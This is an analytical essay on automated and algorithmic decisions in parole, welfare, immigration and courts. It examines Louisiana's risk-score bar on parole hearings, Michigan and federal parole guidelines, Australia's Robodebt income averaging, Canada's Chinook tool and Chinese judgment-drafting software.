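ProPublica reported that Louisiana paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoners' scores. That count excludes prisoners whose scores kept them from getting a hearing date in the first place.

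The board's own figures suggest that the fall in releases had other causes besides the algorithm. The table combines those figures with the totals for the two previous years from Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026).

| | 2022 and 2023 together | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases heard | 1,785 | 343 | 391 |
| Parole granted | 858 | 71 | 114 |
| Share granted | 48% | 21% | 29% |

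(Verite News counts 714 hearings in 2024 and 2025 together, while the board's figures add up to 734. The board's report is for fiscal year 2025, but its grants match Verite News' total of 185 for the governor's first two calendar years.)

The board's 71 grants in 2024 average about six a month. If it granted about six a month from August, it must also have granted about six a month from January to July, before the score rule applied, so most of the decline would have come before the rule. This timing is approximate because the monthly and yearly figures come from different agencies and a prisoner may leave some time after the board's vote. Jeff Landry, who had campaigned against early release, became governor that January and appointed five of the board's seven members. These new members are a likelier cause of an early decline than a rule that was not yet in force.

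The fall in the share of cases granted is even harder to attribute to the score. Once the rule applied, nearly everyone who got a hearing should have had a low risk rating and three years without a major disciplinary offence, so the board ought to have released a larger share of those it heard. Instead it released 29% in 2025, compared with 48% before Landry took office, which means it had become stricter with people whom the state's own tool rated low-risk.

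The unanimity rule probably contributed. Two of Landry's appointees, Carolyn Stapleton and Steve Prator, have voted for parole in only about 21% of their cases. A panel that must be unanimous can't grant parole more often than its strictest member votes for it. Of the 35 possible three-member panels that the seven members can form, 25 include Stapleton, Prator or both. If all panels are equally likely, most would release few people even if the other members usually voted for parole.

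The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, voted for release nearly twice as often as they did. The board assigns members to cases at random, so much of this difference likely comes from the members rather than their cases. Defenders of human judgment who present the board as a careful alternative to the score need to account for this difference. One unusually strict member can now block the release of a low-risk prisoner who meets the other conditions, which was not possible under the old two-vote rule.

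The board also attributes the decline to harder cases, which it says result from changes in the prison population as well as the law. People convicted of violent offences made up about 43% of prisoners in 2012 and more than 55% in 2025, but that change is too gradual to explain why monthly releases fell by about four-fifths in a year or so. The board's director, Francis Abbott, also says that reforms in 2017 widened eligibility and that the board had since worked through the larger pool of applicants. This could explain some of the fall in hearings, because the number of cases had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

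Fewer people got parole both because the board heard fewer cases and because it granted parole less often. In 2024 and 2025, it heard 734 cases and granted parole in 185, an average of 25%. If it had still granted parole in 48% of those cases, about 353 people would have got it. If it had heard 1,785 cases and granted parole in 25%, about 450 would have. The score rule can account for part of the fall in hearings, as can the longer disciplinary requirement and the smaller pool of applicants.

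The corrections department could measure the rule's effect more directly by counting the prisoners who met every requirement except the low rating, since it has each prisoner's rating, disciplinary record and eligibility date. Until it does, the 70 cancelled hearings are a minimum for the number of prisoners who lost a hearing, and 13,000 is far too high an estimate.

### The case for the law

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications kept the board from prioritizing the prisoners who most deserved release, and that screening by score would make the system more efficient. All 28 Republicans in the state senate voted for the bill and all 11 Democrats voted against it, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024).

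McMath's argument would be strong if the board almost never released people with moderate ratings and their hearings took time from others. But the board's caseload had been falling for years, from about 890 cases annually before Landry took office to 391 in 2025, so it could have heard Alexander as well. Even with a real backlog, a panel could have read the files of moderate-risk prisoners and chosen which to hear.

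Landry justified the wider changes by citing victims and public safety, saying that rehabilitation programmes were returning violent, unrepentant criminals to their neighbourhoods. TIGER is poorly suited to keeping such people in prison, because it estimates the risk of reoffending, not the seriousness of the crime. When its creators studied 15 years of releases, they found that nobody released after a second-degree murder conviction had returned to prison. TIGER rated Andrew Hundley, who had committed such a murder at 15, as low risk. Under the rule, a murderer can therefore get a hearing while a man convicted of drug offences is refused one. The forecasts may well be right, but neither a low nor a moderate rating shows whether someone has repented.

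The state's reoffending figures also give the law only limited support. Within five years, 22.2% of people released on parole returned to prison, compared with 40.3% of those who left at the end of their sentences. The gap suggests that the board, when it could consider everyone, was not releasing the people most likely to return. It doesn't prove that parole reduces reoffending, because the board presumably chose safer people.

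Many of the people the rule excludes will leave prison anyway. Louisiana law shortens some sentences for good behaviour, and the board must then supervise the person's release but cannot prevent it. The state may therefore tell someone that he is too risky for a parole hearing and later release him without one. In 2025 the board began reviewing risk information about prisoners due for this kind of release whose scores had barred them from parole, to decide what conditions and help they needed. This use of risk information is close to what TIGER's creators intended.

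Keeping someone in a state prison costs about $37,000 a year, while supervising them on parole costs $2,200. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, report a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that Louisiana's rollback of parole will double its prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. The score rule could cause only part of that growth, by keeping existing prisoners in for longer. A companion law, Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024), abolished parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed from 1 August 2024.

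### Changing the rules after the crime

Sonja Starr, a law professor, argues that tying parole to a score that a prisoner cannot lower appears to violate the U.S. Constitution, which forbids a state to increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Her reason is that courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence. The objection applies to almost everyone subject to the score rule, because they committed their crimes before it took effect and the companion law denies parole to most later offenders.

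Courts usually decide whether a retroactive change to parole is constitutional by asking whether it creates a sufficient risk of more punishment. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi applied this test in a 2025 case. The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana has reached different results on similar questions. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes the case of Richard Kyles, who at the time of his crime needed votes from a majority of a parole panel. Texas later required two-thirds of the entire board, and the court held that applying this rule to him might be unconstitutional. But Prison Legal News' *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto* reports that the same court rejected a challenge to new rules on commutation, which is a reduction of a sentence. A commutation would only have made that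 prisoner eligible for parole, so any effect on his time in prison was too speculative.

Alexander's position seems closer to Kyles's. He had a hearing date, and the new rule reduced his chance of parole at that hearing to zero. The state could answer that he already needed a unanimous vote, had no right to parole, and can still ask for a commutation. A commutation requires four favourable votes from the pardon board and the governor's approval. The rate at which boards released moderate-risk prisoners before August 2024 would be useful evidence in court. If it was one in three, the rule clearly lengthened some people's time in prison, but the state would have a better argument if it was one in a hundred.

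In March 2026, in *Clifford McGraw v. Tim Hooper, Warden* (FindLaw), the Louisiana Supreme Court overturned a New Orleans court's order to release a man convicted of murder in 1975. It held that the parole board had to consider his application, and that prisoners must bring court challenges about parole in Baton Rouge. Alexander would therefore have to sue there. The court did not address the score rule, so its decision leaves open whether he would win.

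### A score that favours release

Michigan's objective parole law of 2018 gives legal force to a favourable score. The state's parole guidelines assign points for factors such as the crime, the criminal record, conduct in prison and performance in programmes. The score places each prisoner in a high, average or low category for the probability of parole. The board may refuse someone in the high category only for "substantial and compelling" reasons, which it must put in writing.

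Michigan already required such reasons before 2018. The new law lists the acceptable ones, such as a pattern of serious misconduct in prison, a threat to harm someone, or a refusal to take part in required programmes. The seriousness of the crime, as the sentencing judge understood it, is not on the list. A Michigan board therefore can't refuse parole to a prisoner in the high category solely because release would "deprecate" his offence.

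This makes the board's role useful, because a prisoner can answer the reasons it gives. If the board says that he threatened his former wife, he can ask when and deny it. If it says that he refused a course, he can show that the prison never offered him a place. The presumption of release also guards against keeping safe people in prison, a mistake the public rarely hears about. But it protects only people with good scores. If Martin Doyle's 8 points put him in a worse category, the board would still decide his case, but he would have no presumption of release.

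Comparing the share of high-category prisoners whom the board refused before and after Michigan's law would help show whether the law works. The overall grant rate is a poor measure because it includes prisoners in every category and depends on who becomes eligible. If the share fell and reoffending among high-category prisoners did not rise, the law would have freed people whom the board had been refusing without good cause. If the share stayed the same, the board might have learned to fit its refusals to the list. A researcher would also have to check that officials had not started putting fewer people in the high category.

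### Reasons for leaving the guidelines

The federal parole guidelines of the 1970s used a score to set a range of months for a prisoner to serve. Researchers working with the federal parole board studied its past decisions and found that the seriousness of the crime and the prisoner's prospects explained much of what it did. The board then published a grid that combined the two, with the seriousness of the offence down one side and the salient factor score, its measure of prospects, across the top. Under a later version in the Code of Federal Regulations, an adult with a category five offence would normally serve 24 to 36 months if his prognosis was very good and 60 to 72 if it was poor.

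A law Congress passed in 1976 allowed the U.S. Parole Commission, which replaced the board, to go above or below the range only for good cause, and required it to give the prisoner its specific reasons in writing. An examiner still met the prisoner, who could use the meeting to dispute how the examiner had rated his crime or added up his score.

The salient factor score also relied mainly on the past, including earlier convictions, earlier imprisonment and age at the time of the offence, so Louisiana is not unusual in using facts that a prisoner can't change. But a bad record can rule out parole in Louisiana, whereas on the federal grid it moved the expected release date back by months or years. The federal commission could still choose an earlier date if the prisoner gave it a good enough reason.

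When the commission stayed within the grid's range, it could explain a decision largely by naming the offence category and the score. The prisoner learned how he had been classified, but not always why that classification led to so many months. Because the researchers had based the ranges on earlier decisions, the grid could also make an old prejudice look like a neutral rule. But the ranges were public, so critics could see what they were objecting to.

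| | What the score does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana since August 2024 | A moderate or high rating rules out parole | Nothing, before a refusal based on the score; all panel members must agree to a release |
| Michigan since 2018 | A high-category score creates a presumption of release | Decide every case, and give a listed reason for refusing someone in the high category |
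| Federal guidelines | Sets a normal range of months, together with the seriousness of the crime | Hold a hearing, choose a date, and give specific reasons for leaving the range |

A human decision can still be harsh. In August 2025 Ray Soileau asked a Louisiana panel for parole from a 14-year sentence for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who had lost a leg, begged for his release because she needed his help, and the assistant chief of the police department that had arrested him also supported it. Four of the five panel members voted yes. Stapleton voted no because she thought he was a danger to his family, and she told him so. Cases involving violence against the police required a unanimous vote even before 2024, but Soileau now has to wait five years to apply again instead of two. Unlike Alexander, he got a hearing, a reason and someone who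 answered for the refusal, but he also stayed in prison.

Stories like these can't show whether the board or the score is better at choosing whom to release, but Louisiana's records could help. Between 2018 and July 2024, the board paroled some people with moderate ratings, while others with the same rating stayed in prison until good-time release, and both groups were supervised after release. Researchers could compare how many in each group returned to prison, adjusting for age and time served. If the paroled group did much better, its members probably had something in their favour that the score didn't capture, and the 2024 law has stopped the board from acting on it. If the two groups did about equally well, the board was probably no better than chance at choosing among them, and the case for hearing Alexander would rest on what the state owes him rather than on better forecasts.

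## Automated decisions in public administration and courts

In Louisiana, a score can keep a prisoner from getting a hearing, but only people can release him. Welfare departments, immigration offices and courts have split decisions between people and software in other ways, often in far more cases than any parole board hears.

### A debt made by averaging

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, checked payments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, typically a year. The software spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the person could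 get a demand for repayment.

Suppose that a student, Leah Marsh, earned nothing for half the year and received a benefit of $600 a fortnight. She then stopped claiming and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her earnings for the year were $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under the benefit rules in this invented example, each dollar earned above $150 in a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

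| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $425 |
| Total debt | $0 | $5,525 |

If Marsh had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, she really would have owed $5,525. Her yearly income would have been $26,000 either way, so the tax record could not show whether she had reported it honestly. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

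Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) write in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that before the scheme, compliance officers checked such mismatches and contacted the people involved. They quote the inquiry's finding that in the scheme's online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. Terry Carney, a law professor, writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that staff had calculated about 20,000 debts a year, while the software produced 20,000 a week.

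Recipients now had to do the investigating themselves, and they needed payslips, sometimes several years old, to show that they owed nothing. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters did not explain the basis of the debts. If Marsh's letter had said that the government had divided her yearly income by 26, she could have seen the mistake at once. The formula was even simpler than Martin Doyle's parole score, but its simplicity did not help recipients who had not seen it.

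The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the government's use of averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with social security law. In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Carney's broader count is 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money that she says he did not owe.

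The government promised to refund what it had collected and agreed to pay another $112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

An officer who obtained Marsh's payslips would have found that she owed nothing, but one who only confirmed the average would have approved the false debt, because the arithmetic was correct. Putting a person back into the process would therefore have helped only if that person also had the fortnightly figures. The fault lay in the method rather than the software, and the judge in the class action said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. Automation let them apply it to far more people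 than their staff could have reached.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* reports that a similar system in Michigan, called MIDAS, accused more than 40,000 people of owing money, and that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process on departments' websites, rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend that a person decide every case. The recommended measures would probably have exposed the averaging. But Carney notes that the government rejected another of the commission's proposals, to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so departments may still be able to hide the details of a future scheme, including its mistakes.

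### Software that may approve but not refuse

Canada's immigration department uses software to assess applications from within the country to extend a study permit. According to Immigration News Canada, the software can find an applicant eligible in routine cases, but it cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. It sends non-routine cases to an officer. Officers also check every applicant for security risks and criminality, and make the final decision.

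The principle is that human involvement matters more for refusals than for grants. Someone who gets what he applied for has nothing to contest, seldom needs to know why, and is unlikely to complain that no person considered what the decision would mean for him. Canada's directive on automated decisions reflects a similar idea by requiring departments to explain refusals at its higher impact levels.

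The principle works well for study permits because a mistaken extension rarely harms anyone in particular. It is less convincing for parole. If software released every prisoner with a low risk score, a woman one of them had attacked could object that nobody had listened to her first. Some grants therefore also need a person to decide them, for the sake of people other than the applicant. Louisiana has adopted the opposite principle, reserving human review for prisoners who might be released. This guards against dangerous releases, but it denies review to the prisoners with the most reason to want it.

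Software that can only approve applicants still affects those it doesn't approve. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* argues that automatically approving someone's eligibility is already an interim decision. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 800 qualify, and software approves 600 of them. Officers receive the other 400 files, half of which deserve approval. An officer who used to approve eight applicants in ten should now approve five in ten, and she may start to suspect applicants just because their files reach her. The department could test for this by sending officers some unmarked files that the software would have approved and counting the refusals.

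The 200 qualified applicants whom the software did not approve also wait longer than the 600, although their claims are just as good. If most of them come from the same few countries, the system treats those nationalities worse without refusing anybody. A department that reported only refusals would miss this, so it should also publish waiting times by nationality.

### Officers with ready-made reasons

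Reserving refusals for officers protects applicants only if the officers consider each application properly. Many Canadian visa officers use Chinook, an in-house tool based on Microsoft Excel that arranges applicants' details in columns. According to the Federal Court of Canada, one part of the tool offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant. The immigration department, IRCC, says in its February 2022 briefing, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making*, that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence or decision-making algorithm. In a 2024 briefing with the same title, it reports that a December 2020 sample study found an efficiency gain of 18 to 30%. Conference slides from the University of Toronto (2023) give an average of 11 minutes, apparently per application.

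A refusal prepared with Chinook is a human decision, but the officer may choose the result first and pick a reason from the list afterwards. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* describes the refusal of Abigail Ocran, who lived in Ghana and wanted to study business in Calgary. The refusal letter said that the person paying for her studies, who was her uncle in Canada, was too remote a connection, and that her family ties to Canada made it doubtful that she would leave. Both reasons could be true, since an uncle might be unreliable with money and still be a reason to stay, but they read as if someone had chosen each without thinking about the other.

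The government did not disclose that an officer had used Chinook on Ocran's application until after she went to court. A judge dismissed her case in February 2022 and found the officer's reasons reasonable. In another briefing that year, IRCC took the ruling as support for its view that decisions made with Chinook are as defensible as any others. That may be true in court, but the applicant, like a prisoner refused parole, still can't tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

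In a later case, *Mehrara* (2024), the judge set aside a study permit refusal because the officer's reasons did not respond adequately to the applicant, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The applicants had also wanted to know how the officer had used Chinook, but Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the judge did not think such a case was the right place to examine that question. Courts can therefore catch a stock reason that plainly doesn't fit the file, but they are much less likely to catch one that fits by luck, and they see only the refusals of people who sue.

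Critics also point to refusal rates. McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook* cites a reported rise in the refusal rate for international students from 34% in 2018 to 53% in 2020, about the time the tool arrived. This is weak evidence because the pandemic also began in 2020, and the applicants may have changed. Since officers can choose whether to use Chinook, the department could learn more by randomly assigning files to officers who use it and officers who don't, then comparing their refusal rates and how specific their reasons are.

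### Judgments that a judge only signs

Some Chinese courts reportedly use software to write the whole first draft of a judgment. Kristina Stern, a judge on the Court of Appeal in New South Wales, discusses one such platform, Phoenix, in her *Commentary on John Tasioulas*. Phoenix analyzes the case and then drafts a judgment, which a judge reviews and signs. Stern cites an April 2025 report in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that courts had used Phoenix in more than 15,000 cases and that it had raised efficiency by nearly 40%.

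The 40% figure is ambiguous. It could mean that judges finish 40% more cases in a day, and so spend about 29% less time on each, or that they spend 40% less time on each case, and so finish about 67% more. Neither figure would show how often judges change the outcome in the draft or whether they read it closely. Courts could test how closely judges read by planting errors in drafts, as a parole agency could do with its reviewers.

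A judge who signs a draft can reject it, so she avoids the spokesperson problem, in which an official has to defend a decision she could not change. But she may still not have reached her own decision. Stern says many judges see their work as reasoning towards a conclusion, not back from one. When a draft already contains a result, the judge is likely to ask whether she can defend it, which is an easier question than what the result should be. In a close case she might be able to defend either result, so she could honestly sign a judgment for one side when she would have decided for the other without a draft.

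The judge could avoid this by recording her decision and main reasons before she opens the draft, or before the software writes it. This would save less time, but the software would still do most of the typing and summarising.

Court rules on the use of AI vary. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI output was only for reference and that judges must make the decisions and take responsibility for them. A judge who skims an AI draft and signs it has arguably complied. Guidelines for judges in New South Wales, issued in November 2024, are stricter and bar judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment.

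Stern also warns that tools classed as support can influence results. In one of her examples, which seems fairly harmless, an English appeal judge asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, satisfied himself that the summary was accurate, and used it in his judgment. But Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a system called VICTOR to help filter appeals, and a litigant whose appeal is filtered out may lose the chance to argue it. Singapore's judiciary is considering software that would give parties in some high-volume cases an early indication of the outcome. If a party drops a good claim because the software predicts that he will lose, the software has in effect settled his case without an official decision.

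### The cost of a person's time

Governments automate mostly to save money and time. At the old rate of 20,000 debts a year, Australian staff would have needed almost 40 years to work through Robodebt's 794,000. If the government had instead hired officers to spend two hours on each debt, getting payslips from the employer and redoing the calculation, the work would have taken about 1.6 million hours, or roughly 230 full-time officers for as long as the scheme ran. At $100 an hour including overheads, it would have cost about $159 million. The settlements of 2021 and 2026 came to $660.5 million, not counting refunds. The two hours and the $100 are guesses, but checking would have cost less than the settlements at anything up to about $830 per debt.

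Slower checks would also not have harmed Marsh, because she would have kept her money in the meantime. But for people waiting for a visa, a benefit or a parole hearing, a careful human decision in six months may be worse than an automated one today. One can reasonably argue that software should decide these cases at once and that a person should hear the appeals.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 prisoners must each wait six months for a parole hearing, and the board would release 400 of them. Software could decide all the cases now and would agree with the board, except that it would refuse 50 of those 400. The board would release those 50 after six months if they appealed, but otherwise they would wait two years for another decision.

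| Arrangement | Calculation | Years in prison for the 400 while they wait |
|---|---|---|
| The board hears everyone | 400 × 0.5 | 200 |
| Software decides, and all 50 appeal | 50 × 0.5 | 25 |
| Software decides, and 5 of the 50 appeal | 5 × 0.5 + 45 × 2 | 92.5 |
| Software decides, and nobody appeals | 50 × 2 | 100 |
| Software can only release, and the board hears the other 650 | 50 × 0.5 | 25 |

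Even if nobody appeals, automation halves the total time in prison. But 350 prisoners go home six months earlier, while 50 stay 18 months longer than if the board had heard everyone. That is hard to justify to the 50 by pointing to the average. The advantage also depends on the software being fairly accurate. If it wrongly refused more than 100 of the 400 and nobody appealed, the total time in prison would be longer than with the board.

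The last arrangement, which is close to Canada's, does as well as the second without requiring anyone to appeal. The board would also have 350 fewer cases, which should shorten the wait. In practice, software would release some prisoners whom the board would have kept in prison, and a state would have to weigh the crimes they committed against the time it saved.

The number of people who appeal is therefore crucial, and very few did under Robodebt. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached an independent tribunal, which would be about 400 of the 794,000. People first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department often took longer than the 49 days it allowed itself. It also avoided issuing the final decisions people needed to go to the tribunal. Hundreds of thousands of these people did not owe what the department claimed, but a department might take so few appeals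 as a sign that people accepted its decisions.

Recipients who did reach the tribunal often won, and in about 210 cases it ruled against the averaging method. The government appealed none of these rulings, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from them. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the government chose not to appeal so that it could avoid a ruling it would have to apply to everyone. Human review on appeal corrected a few hundred debts, while the software kept producing thousands more each week.

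A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. It can publish important rulings and report recurring problems to ministers and agencies, and an agency has three months to say what it has done about them. Carney considers this a real improvement, but nothing guarantees that the agency will fix the problem. The tribunal's first such report concerned how the department had assigned people's income to fortnights. An advisory council then declined to investigate, but the department suspended recovery of the affected debts.

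An agency can find errors in its software without waiting for appeals by checking a random sample of decisions. If one Robodebt demand in five was false, checking 100 a week would have found about 20 false ones each week. If each check took two hours, this would have required about six officers. The officers would have had to obtain payslips themselves, because every debt would have looked correct when checked only against the tax office's yearly figures.
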